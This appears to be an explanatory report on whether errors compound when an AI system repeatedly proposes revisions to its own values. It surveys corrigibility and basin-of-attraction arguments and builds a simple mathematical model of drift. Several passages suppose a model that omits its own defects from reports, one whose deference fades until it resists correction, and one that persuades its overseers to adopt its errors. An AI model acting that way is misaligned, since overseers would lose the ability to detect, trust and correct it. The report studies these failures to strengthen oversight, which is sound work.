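# Do errors compound when an AI repeatedly proposes revisions to its own values?

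## How a revision round works and where error enters

An AI system can take part in changing its own values, meaning the tendencies that show in what it does and recommends, regardless of what, if anything, lies behind them. In each revision round, the system drafts a change, people approve it, and developers train the system to adopt it. The retrained system then drafts the next change. Training rarely produces exactly the change that people approved, so over many rounds the small errors could either correct themselves or accumulate.

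Suppose the developers of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask it what it would change about its own behaviour. It proposes to be "more candid about uncertainty", and the overseers, the people who decide on such changes, approve. The training mostly works. The new model admits that it is unsure where the old one gave a shaky answer with confidence. But it has also become more hesitant to disagree, and when a user states something false, it now tends to call the matter open. Nobody proposed or approved this second change, and the altered model then drafts the next proposal.

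The case is invented, but parts of it resemble real practice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, credits several of those models with giving feedback on the drafts and often writing first-draft text.

### Four places where error can enter

Error can enter through the wording of the proposal. "More candid about uncertainty" might mean attaching a probability to each answer, saying "I don't know" sooner, or volunteering the best argument against one's own view. A model could acquire any one of these habits without the others. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the same difficulty about telling a model to be "just". What that word requires depends on culture and is likely to shift with language and era, so the paper proposes supplementing principles with human decisions about a wide range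 of particular cases. For candour, one useful case would be a user who is plainly wrong and a model that has good grounds for saying so. If the proposal had included that case, the overseers would have had to decide whether the model should voice its disagreement before they approved the change.

Even when a proposed sentence is well drafted, error can enter when the overseers read it. They approve the sentence as they understand it, and they may have pictured a medical question with thin evidence but never an argument with a mistaken user. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies Constitutional AI, a method of training models from written principles, and finds ambiguity both in how rules are written and in how they are applied. It proposes a remedy for each, drawn from American law. Vague rules would go through a refining procedure modeled on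 the agencies that clarify statutes, and interpretation would be limited in ways like those that constrain judges. The paper does not try to remove all ambiguity, since some of it reflects legitimate trade-offs. In a revision round, people apply the new rule at least twice. The overseers apply it to imagined cases when they decide whether to approve it, and whoever prepares the training data applies it again, possibly with a different interpretation.

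In the training step, error can enter through the data or through the update itself. Someone, possibly the model, first has to turn the approved sentence into examples of better and worse answers. In Constitutional AI, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the AI uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses. Suppose that most of the examples reward a hedged answer and hardly any show a firm contradiction. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that answers like the rewarded ones become more likely. Developers can't adjust candour separately, so a change that produces more hedging on hard questions can also produce more hedging with mistaken users.

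Something similar has happened with warmth, another agreeable trait. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models to be warmer and found that they also became more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. Using 439,960 observations, they estimated how warmth training and a user's stating a belief each affect the chance of a wrong answer, and the extra effect of combining the two. The extra effect is the relevant one here because it distinguishes a change in how the model treats a user's opinion from a general loss of accuracy. The study covers only one round of training for one trait, so it shows that a side effect like the one in the candour example can occur, but not how often.

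The last step is to test the result. The overseers might check whether the new model expresses doubt on questions it tends to get wrong, and pass it because it does. A test of candour alone would not detect the hesitation to disagree, but there are tests for that too. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) measures deference by checking whether a model's judgement changes once the user's own view is revealed. A score of 0.5 means the user's view makes no difference, and a higher score means the model leans towards it. Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model, scored 0.56. But the overseers could not learn from a single score like this what their training had done. They would have to think of running the test, and they would need the score from before the round for comparison.

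### Residual, approved target and drift

The approved revision is the change that the overseers accepted, as they understood it. The trained effect is the change that training made to the system's dispositions. The residual of a round is the trained effect minus the approved revision. In the example, the residual is the new reluctance to disagree.

Over many rounds, we also need to track the values the system should now have. These are its starting values plus every revision approved so far, and we call them the approved target. Drift is the distance between the approved target and the system's present values.

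In an invented example, the original model scores 5 out of 10 for candour about uncertainty and 5 for readiness to disagree. The overseers approve two more points of candour, so the approved target is 7 and 5, but training produces a model at 7 and 4. The residual is minus one point of readiness to disagree, and the drift is one point. The two-point gain in candour is the larger change, and anyone comparing the new model with the original would notice it first, but it isn't drift, because the overseers approved it. If training then carries out another ten approved revisions exactly, the system may end up far from where it began, but its drift will still be one point.

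Under these definitions, drift is the size of the sum of all the residuals, taking their directions into account. If a later round happened to restore one point of readiness to disagree, its residual would be equal and opposite to the earlier one, and drift would return to zero.

The four sources of error appear in these accounts in different ways. Vague wording and a mistaken reading both produce a residual, because the training follows the text while the approved revision is what the overseers had in mind. Faulty data or an update with side effects produces one directly. A bad test doesn't change the weights, but it either lets an existing residual through to the next round or raises a false alarm that leads the developers to change something that was right.

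The accounts have limits. Real dispositions do not come on ten-point scales, and no file contains the approved target, so people have to reconstruct it from the original model and a record of what they meant at each approval. Drift also does not measure how bad a system is. If overseers knowingly approve a harmful change and training carries it out faithfully, the drift is zero.

### Written principles and weights

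A system's written principles and the dispositions in its weights can each drift. The principles may be a list or a longer document describing how the system should behave, while the dispositions show only in what the system does. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but warns in it that Claude's behaviour may not match.

In the candour example, the error is in the weights. The text is fine, and the one sentence it gained had been read by everybody. An error can also enter through the text. A model asked to tidy up its principles might merge two of them and lose a clause about contradicting users when the facts are clear. Its weights would not change, so it would go on contradicting users as before until the next training run used the shortened text. Catching both kinds of error before then requires checking both the text and the model's behaviour.

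*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that much of Anthropic's document is deliberately vague in its exact prescriptions, so a great deal depends on the training process. The vaguer the text is, the more training determines the system's actual values, and training is the stage where overseers have the least to read.

The distinction also determines how an error can pass from one round to the next. In carried-forward training, each round starts from the weights the previous round produced, so a residual in those weights carries over. In reset training, the developers return to the original weights every time, and only documents or data pass between rounds. The hesitation to disagree could survive a reset only if it had affected the documents or data, for instance through a principle the hesitant model had drafted.

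### Corrigibility and basins of attraction

The hope that errors will correct themselves rests mostly on a property called corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced the notion in a 2015 workshop paper. By the definition in its abstract, a system is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Much of the paper is about how to build an agent that has no incentive to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button or to press it itself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses the word more broadly in *Corrigibility*, a post of June 2017. His corrigible system helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes. It also keeps them informed and in control, and helps ensure that their AI systems continue to do all of this.

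In this report, corrigibility means a system's disposition to accept and assist correction by its overseers, including correction of its own flaws. A model that only accepts correction lets its developers retrain it and does not interfere, which is roughly what Askell and colleagues mean by "corrigible," but it need not point out any flaws. A model that also assists correction would, for example, report when drafting its next proposal that it seems to have become slow to contradict people, if it could detect the change.

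A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a repeated process ends up in the same state. The inside of a bowl is an example, because a marble placed anywhere in it rolls to the bottom. A broad basin tolerates large errors in the starting point. Christiano claims that corrigibility has a broad basin, so that a system that is corrigible enough tends to become more so. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, December 2025) disputes this description. In revision rounds, the bottom of the bowl moves, because each approval shifts the approved target. A system is then in the basin if future rounds will reduce its drift, wherever the target is by that time.

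### Why repetition raises a new question

After a single round, the overseers face an ordinary engineering problem. The change they got differs slightly from the one they wanted, and they can compare the new model with the old. The model that proposed the change did not yet have this round's error.

If a round of training makes a model more hesitant to disagree and readier to admit doubt, both changes can affect what it proposes in the next round. The most useful proposal might be to tell the overseers that their last revision had a bad side effect, but the model may leave this out because it would mean disagreeing with them. On the other hand, it might say unprompted that it is unsure whether the training worked as intended. The error has changed the part of the process that might have caught it, and whether that helps or hurts depends on which of the model's dispositions changed. The error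 has more influence if the model also serves as a judge, the person or model that decides which outputs or revisions to keep, since a model that leans towards hedged answers may keep them as training data for its successor.

Approval can also eliminate drift without correcting the original error. Suppose the hesitant model proposes to "voice disagreement only with strong evidence", and the overseers, who find this sensible, approve what they take to be a one-point reduction in readiness to disagree. The approved target moves from 7 and 5 to 7 and 4, where the model already is. Even if training then changes nothing, drift has fallen to zero because the overseers have adopted the error. Whether that counts as a legitimate change of mind depends on whether they would have approved the same proposal from a model without the error, and the definition of drift does not distinguish these cases.

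Formal work on corrigibility also distinguishes one round from many. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), restates five conditions from the 2015 paper: the agent shuts down when asked, does not prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, does not seek to press it itself, builds only successors that also respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. His theorem for a one-round game covers all of these except the condition on successors, which does not apply within a single round. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents, and it bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its objectives with some small error. But Nayebi fixes the agent's values in advance and penalises the agent for changing them or for getting people to change them. A model that drafts revisions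 to its own values does what this penalty is meant to discourage, so the guarantee, as it stands, does not apply to revision rounds.

Over many rounds, drift may shrink if the system or its overseers remove more error in each round than training adds. It may add up if every round leaves a residual of about the same size and in the same direction. Or it may grow faster as it accumulates, if a system with more drift makes worse proposals or judgements and so produces larger residuals. Christiano allows for something like each of these when he writes that a distortion in an agent's values might persist or drift further as agents build other agents, and that a corrigible agent would prefer to have it corrected. For example, a drift of one point after the first round would run 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ if each later round halves it; 1, 2, 3, 4 if each adds a point; and 1, 2, 4, 8 if each doubles it. Steady addition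 and doubling give the same figures for the first two rounds and differ only from the third.

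## The argument that a partly corrigible system repairs itself

Whether drift shrinks or grows over many rounds depends partly on whether the system reports its own errors and helps to remove them. Christiano's *Corrigibility* gives a reason to expect that it will. He calls the account "not at all formal", but it has been influential. Even Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, writes that the idea motivates much of the alignment research that uses current methods.

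### From accepting correction to self-repair

The argument concerns what Christiano calls an act-based agent, a system that acts on what its overseers want in the short term. Some of those wants are about the system itself. People want to be able to turn it off and fix it, and they don't want it to lie to them. A system that acts on such wants will accept correction without any special mechanism. By contrast, theorists tend to picture goal-directed systems as resisting correction, since an agent with fixed goals normally has a reason to stop anyone from changing them.

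The next premise is that a system can get these particular wants right even when it is wrong about much else. It can predict that people will object to a plan designed to mislead them without having an accurate model of human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, suggested that this only looks easy from a human point of view. Christiano replies that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a deceptive plan, so a system that can do the second should manage the first. He also expects systems to get better at this prediction as they become more capable. In the candour example, the model may have a poor idea of how firmly it should contradict a mistaken user and still be able to predict that its overseers would want to hear about a side effect of the last revision.

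A corrigible agent would help to repair its values as well as accept corrections to them, because it prefers successors that share its overseers' preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseers would rather have the rough version improved. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted copy of its overseers' values, it will tend to pass the distortion on. After the first round of the candour example, the model scores 4 for readiness to disagree, and the approved target is 5. A model that valued its present disposition for its own sake would defend the 4, whereas a corrigible model would treat it as its current estimate of what the overseers want and help them to check it.

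If this argument holds, developers don't need to get every value exactly right. Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to walking on a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the sides guide the walker back. He applies the same reasoning to value drift. As AI systems become more powerful, their values may shift, but the systems will keep trying to correct and manage the shift unless it is large enough to disrupt their corrigibility. Developers could then focus on preventing separate failures and worry less about each slight disturbance.

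The system's reason for accepting correction matters. An agent may cooperate only because it shares its overseers' long-term values and thinks that cooperation serves those values. Christiano regards this as fragile, because a slight difference in values would make it and its overseers adversaries. Suppose the candour model accepts retraining because it expects retraining to make it better for users, but the last round left it hesitant to contradict users because it now treats contradiction as bad for them. It would then have a reason to leave this hesitation out of its next proposal. An act-based model with the same hesitation would still have a reason to mention it, because its overseers would want to know.

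Christiano attaches several reservations to the argument. He accepts that some small changes to a mind would make it stop being corrigible, and says that designers have to build systems whose likely successors remain corrigible. His discussion mostly concerns situations like those in training. The reservation that bears directly on revision rounds is that if a system has to learn corrigibility from training, its corrigibility is open to the ordinary failures of training and doesn't adequately protect against them. A residual is one of those failures. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect a corrigible system to help repair a bad side effect on candour, but much less reason to expect training to leave its corrigibility intact.

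### Staying corrigible and becoming more so

The ravine picture supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an already corrigible system will not drift away from corrigibility at random, because it watches for such changes and helps to reverse them. The second is that a partly corrigible system will help its designers make it fully corrigible, even if they began with a rough definition of what they wanted.

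Completing a faulty definition of corrigibility is harder than staying corrigible, which only requires a system to recognise departures from a standard it already has. To complete the definition, the system must recognise that the standard is wrong while using that standard to judge. Suppose the overseers taught the candour model that assisting correction means answering their questions honestly, but forgot to include volunteering information they hadn't asked for. The model could follow this definition perfectly and never mention the omission. It would mention it only if it had some broader grasp of what the overseers wanted.

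Repeated revision depends on a strong form of the claim about staying corrigible, and that claim must hold in every round. A careful system can refuse to propose a change that it expects to make it less honest, but it can't refuse a residual, which nobody proposed. It encounters the error only after training has altered its dispositions. So a system that training has just pushed slightly away from corrigibility must still be disposed to return, and the basin must be wider than the push that one round of training can give.

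Developers who started with a fully corrigible system wouldn't need the claim that a partly corrigible one will become fully corrigible. But in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely or had a training method they believed would ensure it. Developers who can't yet define corrigibility can't know that they are starting with a fully corrigible system, so they need both claims.

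It is also hard to tell from a system's record how close it is to full corrigibility. Suppose a model helps with every correction except those that would make it upset users. Its overseers try a thousand corrections, to its style, its facts and its handling of dangerous requests, and it cooperates with 998. If the defect they need to fix is its reluctance to disagree with users, that correction falls under the exception. The model is outside the basin on that subject, so its high rate of cooperation doesn't show that it will soon repair itself.

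### Defects that show only later

Gillen bases his case on the fact that neither the system nor its overseers can repair a defect they can't detect. He describes the basin as a version of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, work out what went wrong and fix it. Corrigibility makes the process safer because the AI doesn't interfere. Gillen expects the process to quickly fix every problem that tests can reveal and then "run out of fuel", with the main problems still there.

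Gillen compares the problem to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders will soon find the leaks and excess drag, but the ship must also survive a storm in mid-ocean after ten years of wear, and no lake can produce those stresses. To prepare for them, the builders need a theory of waves, corrosion and human error. The storm stands for the point when an AI has helped to run ten large research projects, made approved improvements to itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen doubts that anyone has the theory to predict from early tests what its goals will be by then.

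A smaller gap between test and use would be enough to hide the hesitation in the candour example. The overseers might test the new model on short exchanges in which a user gets a date or a capital city wrong, and find that it corrects the user every time. The hesitation might appear only after a user has argued a point for an hour, or when an overseer is wrong about a draft principle. The model could be fully cooperative and still have nothing to report. Gillen allows that a system may find some of its flaws by introspection, but he thinks it is guessing, as the researchers are, about the situations that matter most.

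One reader of the post asked why there couldn't be a middle ground, in which the system begins to encounter the new situation, notices something its developers didn't intend, and tells them while it still wants to. Gillen conceded that this can happen, but said most of the cases he could think of were abrupt. For example, people who realize they don't endorse one of their habits generally realize it all at once. The reply was that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that many lose a religious faith in stages. Gillen accepted the loss of faith as a decent analogy, but still thought a hidden flaw could become active in many ways that were hard to catch.

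Revising in rounds seems to help the overseers, at least early on. It divides a long change into short ones, and the overseers can question the model after each. A few rounds of work on a chatbot's candour also take it less far from the conditions it was tested in than ten research projects would. The advantage shrinks if the system starts to change itself between rounds, or if a single round changes a lot.

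Gillen's further objection applies even when people notice the defect. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour from a model is to train against examples of it. This makes the behaviour go away, but the developers don't know whether they have removed its cause or taught the model to pass their tests. Suppose the overseers find the hesitation and add five hundred training examples of a model firmly correcting a user about a fact. This may fix the problem if its cause was narrow, but if the cause was a general tendency to avoid friction, the model may learn to be firm only in exchanges that resemble the examples and still avoid friction when it drafts proposals. The overseers would then be worse off in one respect, because the test that exposed the problem would no longer detect it.

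Gillen accepts that every problem caught must improve the odds at least a little, but he thinks the benefit levels off soon, and he calls the iterative route "near guaranteed to fail". The phrase is a figure of speech, based on imagining designs that would pass every available test and misbehave later, and then judging how many of them are plausible. He admits that this exercise can mislead in either direction, because someone hunting for flaws will invent far-fetched ones and someone attached to the intended design will miss real ones. His point about diagnosis, that several different causes can produce the same passing score, doesn't depend on the estimate. A system's willingness to be corrected doesn't remove that problem unless the system can also tell its overseers which cause is at work.

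### Errors in the search for errors

A system's dispositions for finding mistakes come from the same training as its other dispositions, so a residual can affect them too. In the candour example, this could happen in two ways. The model might still detect that it gives way to users but leave this out of its proposal, because mentioning it would mean disagreeing with overseers who think the last round went well. Or the round might have changed what the model counts as a mistake. When it read a transcript in which it failed to contradict a false statement, it would then classify the failure as proper modesty and find nothing to report.

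In the comments on Armstrong's post, Christiano suggests that an overseer ask the system what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it admits that it is trying to change the overseer's mind, the overseer can object, and a corrigible system will then stop. If it lies, further questions will probably expose an inconsistency unless it constructs an elaborate set of lies, which would be a far more blatant failure than the original one. Christiano therefore hopes that enough questions would separate cooperative systems from determined deceivers, with few systems in between.

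The hesitant model is one such case. It has no plan to deceive anyone, and it may sincerely answer "no" when asked whether it has become less willing to disagree. Armstrong replied to Christiano that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers, especially for an AI that gains from doing so. The hesitant model's answers could mislead people even if it gained nothing.

Still, an error in one faculty leaves overseers others to work with, such as the model's new readiness to admit doubt. They can also use the defect to detect it. An overseer could ask the model in two separate conversations whether it has become too agreeable, wording the question once to suggest that it has and once to suggest that it hasn't. If the model agrees both times, its answers reveal the problem it couldn't report. This works only if the overseer already suspects such a problem and uses a check that doesn't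 depend on the model's own judgement.

### Deference that wears out

Some designs make a system accept correction by keeping it uncertain about what people want. The system treats each correction as evidence and revises its estimate. Over many rounds this could cause trouble, because the more the system has learned, the less weight it gives to the next correction. Researchers call the end point "fully updated deference", where the system has, by its own estimate, learned all it can from its overseers and has no further reason to defer to them.

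One commenter on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputed this danger, arguing that a good reasoner never becomes impossible to correct. If the sun stopped rising in the east, people would change their minds, however many sunrises they had seen. In the same way, an AI faced with frightened people who want to shut it down should conclude that it has missed something, perhaps that their values have changed. Gillen answered that such a system behaves corrigibly for a certain number of updates and then stops. As he understands it, corrigibility was meant to keep a system correctable even if its designers had made mistakes about its goals. The commenter thought this was impossible, and was willing to accept that a system that understood human values at least as well as people do would eventually treat people only as a source of data.

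Suppose that over twenty revision rounds the overseers approve gentler and gentler wording, and in the twenty-first they ask the model to be blunt. A model that defers only while it is uncertain might take this request for a mistake and interpret it as mildly as possible. If the model drafted most of the earlier proposals, its confidence also rests partly on evidence it helped produce. Christiano's act-based agent is supposed to avoid this problem. It turns off when someone presses the button simply because that person wants it to, and it doesn't need to learn anything from the press. His argument for self-repair depends on developers getting this kind of deference, but in a few early rounds it might look exactly like deference that fades as the model becomes more certain.

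### Two ways of being close

Max Harms, who proposed that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, relied on the same picture as Christiano. In a passage Gillen quotes, Harms expected almost-corrigible systems to "assist, rather than resist, being made more corrigible". Gillen says he has recently had some success talking through his objections with people including Harms.

The picture of a basin may make steady improvement look easier than it is, because a system can be close to corrigible in its behaviour without being close in its weights. The nearest set of weights that would make it behave exactly as it should might be far away, or might require a different design. Conversely, a small change to the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom by small movements, each of which takes it lower. But if developers can reach full corrigibility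 only by rebuilding much of the system, they have to make a leap, and even Christiano promises safety only for systems that don't leap to another part of the landscape.

Even a small shortfall may be hard to repair. On the invented ten-point scale, the candour model is one point short on readiness to disagree. Suppose that the same weights largely govern its politeness, its hedging and its avoidance of conflict. To restore the missing point, the developers might have to retrain all three, which could leave a larger error than the one they set out to remove. Because a model can change in many directions, a correction in one direction may also move it out of the basin in another.

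Small repairs are still possible. Developers can try the mildest change that might work and discard it if the result is worse. But they can't infer that a short, safe path to the target exists just because the model's behaviour is already close to it. Someone has to find that path, and the model's willingness to be repaired helps only somewhat.

### Overseers who are mistaken too

The argument so far assumes that the overseers know what they want. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that they may be wrong. In that case the overseers, alone or together with the AI, are an agent with a distorted version of the overseers' true values. They may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, or prefer advisers who confirm what they already believe. If so, a corrigible system that follows their preferences is safe only if there is a second basin,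 which draws people towards the values they would hold if they weren't mistaken. Dai adds that this basin, if it exists, would also draw in AI systems that try to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose part of the advantage that Christiano claimed for it.

Dai's objection assumes, as he says, that people can be wrong about their own values. In the terms used for revision rounds, he is objecting to the approved target more than claiming that values drift. Even if the candour model reports its reluctance to disagree, overseers who dislike being contradicted may approve that reluctance. It would then no longer count as drift, but the model's behaviour would be unchanged.

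The AI can also influence what its overseers want. Armstrong gives the example of a valet whose ageing billionaire employer wants to look at family photographs before deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet could tilt the decision by putting certain pictures on top, but he should fairly clearly offer a representative selection instead. It is much less clear what he should do if the billionaire asks him to explain what makes a charity good, because whatever he emphasises will shape the standard by which the billionaire later judges the valet's advice. Overseers are in much the same position when they ask a model how its values could be better.

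In the comments on Armstrong's post, Dai extended the case to an AI that is completely honest but gives some kinds of moral argument too much weight, and explains them so clearly that they become very persuasive. The user asks every sensible question, gets honest answers, and ends up believing something false. Dai said that if corrigibility means deferring to the user as they were at the start, nothing pushes the AI back towards the user's original belief. If it means deferring to the user as they are now, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it by persuading the user.

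Christiano chose the present user and agreed that the AI could move the basin. He said the aim was for the AI to influence people's values only in the ways they want. Dai feared that small errors about which influences people want could compound. Christiano accepted that corrigibility alone doesn't solve this problem, but he gave it a lower priority than corrigibility. He thought it plausible that social changes over the last few centuries, such as compulsory schooling and weaker family ties, had altered people's values without their endorsement more than AI would.

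In the first reply to Dai's 2022 post, a commenter gives a reason for hope about the second basin. A system that worked out values roughly as careful people do would keep looking for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its best current idea of what a mistake is. If it started close enough to the truth, it could remove mistakes faster than it introduced them. The commenter thinks so because it is harder to be wrong about broad principles of thinking than about particular values, and because people can observe which principles prove useful. Simply building each system from the current best guess would be more like a random walk.

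If the reply holds for candour, overseers who wrongly believe that a model should never contradict an expert could still discover and correct their error by regularly comparing the model's advice with how things turned out. But somebody has to speak up when the comparison goes badly, and a model that has become reluctant to disagree slows the correction. Whether overseers correct mistakes faster than new ones arise then depends on how much of the checking they leave to the model. Dai responded by asking whether people would be careful enough. By his generous estimate in 2022, the equivalent of three people worked full time on how we reason about philosophy or on our preferences about our own preferences, in relation to AI risk.

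Another commenter on the same post suggested that people and a cooperative AI might take a series of steps that each seem reasonable to the people of the time, and arrive at any of several stable outcomes, some of which the people at the start would have found terrible. Careful inquiry doesn't obviously rule this out. In the candour example, overseers could approve one point less disagreement in each of five rounds and take the target from 5 to 0. Each reduction might look small, and nobody would have asked the first round's overseers about the full reduction, which they might well have refused.

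### Random errors with a one-way filter

Training errors could be completely random and still leave a system worse at accepting correction, because the repair process removes some kinds of error more reliably than others. If a round makes the candour model a little too fond of long answers, the model can mention this, and its overseers can see it and will probably fix it. If a round makes the model reluctant to report its faults, the overseers lose their usual source of reports. As they correct the errors they can see over many rounds, those that remain will disproportionately be the kind that interfere with repair, even though no one chose them and the model never planned to keep them.

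Suppose that each round of revision has a 2 per cent chance of producing an error that stops the model from reporting its faults, and that nobody ever repairs such an error. The chance that the model avoids this error for 50 rounds is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. There is therefore about a 64 per cent chance that the model no longer reports its faults after 50 rounds, even if the overseers fix every other error one round after it arises.

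The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody repairs the error. If the overseers have tests that don't rely on the model's reports, and these have a 50 per cent chance of leading to a repair in each later round, the model will be in the silent state in only about 4 per cent of rounds in the long run. Both sets of numbers are invented. A defect that survives because it is hard to see may also be harmless, and a model can stop reporting its faults without acquiring hostile goals. But its overseers could no longer take a lack of complaints as a sign that training was going well, and they would have reason to test most carefully the dispositions that their other repairs depend on.

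### What a successful repair requires

Christiano's argument holds in a given round only if someone notices the defect. If only the model notices, it has to disclose what it found. The overseers then have to want the defect gone and diagnose it correctly, so that they train against the general avoidance of friction and not just its appearance in arguments about dates. If noticing, disclosure and diagnosis each succeeded four times in five when the earlier steps had succeeded, the overseers would make a suitable attempt to repair about half of all defects.

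The attempted repair must then remove more error than it adds. Suppose a model scores 7 for candour and 4 for readiness to disagree, and the target is 7 and 5. A repair that raises readiness to disagree to 5 but lowers candour by half a point reduces the drift from one point to half a point. If the repair lowers candour by a full point, the model ends up at 6 and 5, as far from the target as before, even if it took part willingly.

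## A mathematical model of error over many rounds

A repair that removes more error than it adds improves a single round. The outcome of fifty rounds depends on how much of the old error survives each one and how much new error each one brings. The simplest equation that contains both is:

next error = a × present error + b + noise

The error is the signed gap between the system and the approved target on a single trait, and drift is the size of that gap. The number a is the share of the existing error that survives a round. Each round also adds a bias b, which is the same every time, and random noise that averages zero and has standard deviation s. In the candour example, the error could be how many points of readiness to disagree the model has lost. Training examples that always reward slightly too much hedging contribute to b, and chance variation in which examples the developers write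 contributes to the noise. Approved changes don't appear in the equation, because they move the target and, if training works, the system with it.

The equation is an illustration and not a fitted result, and the values of a, b and s below are invented.

Two opposing effects determine a. Repair removes part of the old error, but the old error may also distort the next proposal and so create more error. If repair removes 30 per cent of the error and distortion adds 10 per cent, a is 0.8. Without repair, a would be 1.1. Christiano in effect argues that a is below 1 for any system that is corrigible enough.

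### Settling, accumulating and growing

If a system starts with no error, its mean error is b after one round and ab + b after two, because the noise averages zero. After n rounds it is b(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). The noise from each round is multiplied by a in every later round. Because the noise is independent between rounds, the variances add, and the total variance after n rounds is s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²ⁿ⁻²).

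If a is between 0 and 1, both sums approach a limit. The mean error settles at b/(1−a), which isn't zero. At that level, repair removes as much error each round as bias adds. The standard deviation settles at s/√(1−a²), so individual systems remain scattered around the mean however long the process runs.

If a is exactly 1, old error carries over unchanged. The mean error after n rounds is nb, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the standard deviation is s√n, which grows only with its square root, so noise can hide a bias at first, but the bias eventually exceeds it.

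If a is above 1, each round multiplies the old error before adding to it, and both the mean and the standard deviation grow exponentially.

With b = 0.02 and s = 0.05, the mean error is as follows, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| a | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.07 (0.08) | 0.10 (0.08) | 0.10 (0.08) |
| 1 | 0.10 (0.11) | 0.40 (0.22) | 1.00 (0.35) |
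| 1.1 | 0.12 (0.14) | 1.15 (0.73) | 23.3 (12.8) |

The last entry is impossible on a ten-point scale. Real growth would have to slow before then, but the equation has no term for the slowdown.

The first column matters more for planning an experiment. After five rounds the means differ by less than the scatter between systems, so developers could learn almost nothing from a single run about which case they were in. They would need more than thirty runs of each to separate a = 0.8 from a = 1.1 by two standard errors at that point. Running for longer is a much more efficient way to find out, although it can't settle every case. With a = 0.99, the mean error after 20 rounds is 0.36, close to the 0.40 for a = 1, even though the error for a = 0.99 would eventually level off at 2.

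Discussions of errors "compounding" often fail to distinguish these cases. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that losing 1 per cent of safety compliance per generation, too little for monitoring to catch, adds up to a 40 per cent loss after 50 generations. The 1 per cent is assumed, not measured. The loss also slows down, because each generation loses 1 per cent of what remains. Losing a full percentage point each time would add up to 50 per cent. In the equation, a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, so the error settles at b/(1−a) = 1, which is complete loss. The error can therefore settle at an unacceptable level even when a is below 1.

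### Theorems with the same structure

A similar equation appears in proofs about generative models, which produce images, text or movements. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) analyses carried-forward training in which each round uses the original real data plus data that the previous version generated and a corrector then improved. Its theorem bounds the distance between the model's weights and the best achievable weights. The starting distance shrinks each round by a constant factor, which corresponds to *a*, and each round adds a small error.

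In the simplest case, where the best model would match the real data perfectly, using 40 generated examples for every 100 real ones gives a factor of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, if nobody corrects the generated data. A corrector that blends the model's output half and half with the ideal output halves this to 0.33. The bound on the long-run error then falls from 3 times the error of one round to 1.5 times. The version without a corrector comes from *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023), which proved that retraining is stable if the first model is good enough and every round keeps enough of the real data.

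These theorems show that repeated training can have an a below 1, but they assume that the model starts close to a fixed target. Gillman and colleagues' corrector also has access to the ideal output. In revision rounds, the target changes with each approval, and no dataset contains it.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) gives a result for the case where a is above 1. In its model, an agent chooses at every step both an action and the policy that will choose its next action. If its choices can fall slightly short of the best available, the worst-case loss grows exponentially, because the agent discounts the future. Suppose it values a reward one step away at 90 per cent of its full value. At the start, a loss on the 20th step then counts for only about 13.5 per cent of its full size, so an agent whose choices are within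 0.02 of the best can accept a change that leads to a loss of 0.15 at that step. The permitted loss rises by 11 per cent a step, and after about 60 steps it reaches the most that the agent could lose.

Suppose an agent instead always makes the best choice according to slightly wrong values. With the same discounting and an error of 0.02 in how it values each step, it loses at most 0.4, however long it runs, because it never accepts a change that looks worse by its nearly correct values. For the candour model, a slightly wrong idea of when to contradict people would therefore be less dangerous than carelessness in comparing proposals. But Tětek and colleagues exclude correction by people and study the worst case, so they show what could happen without overseers, not what usually would.

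### Errors too small to notice

So far, a has been the same for every error, as if the overseers removed a fifth of an error of 0.01 as reliably as a fifth of an error of 1. In practice, people correct only what they notice. Suppose the overseers notice an error only when it exceeds 0.3, so that a is 1 below this threshold and 0.8 above it. Without noise, an error that grows by 0.02 a round reaches the threshold after 15 rounds. The overseers then correct it whenever it is above the threshold and let it grow whenever it is below, which keeps it between about 0.27 and 0.32. This is roughly three times the 0.10 at which it would have settled if they had noticed every error.

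In this example, the sensitivity of the tests limits the error. With a threshold of 0.15, the same system's error would stay between about 0.14 and 0.17. Stronger repairs would help much less, because repairs don't start until the error crosses the threshold.

Without bias, noise would carry the error to the threshold of 0.3 in about 36 rounds on average. Below the threshold the error is a random walk, which takes about (0.3/0.05)² steps to move that far in either direction.

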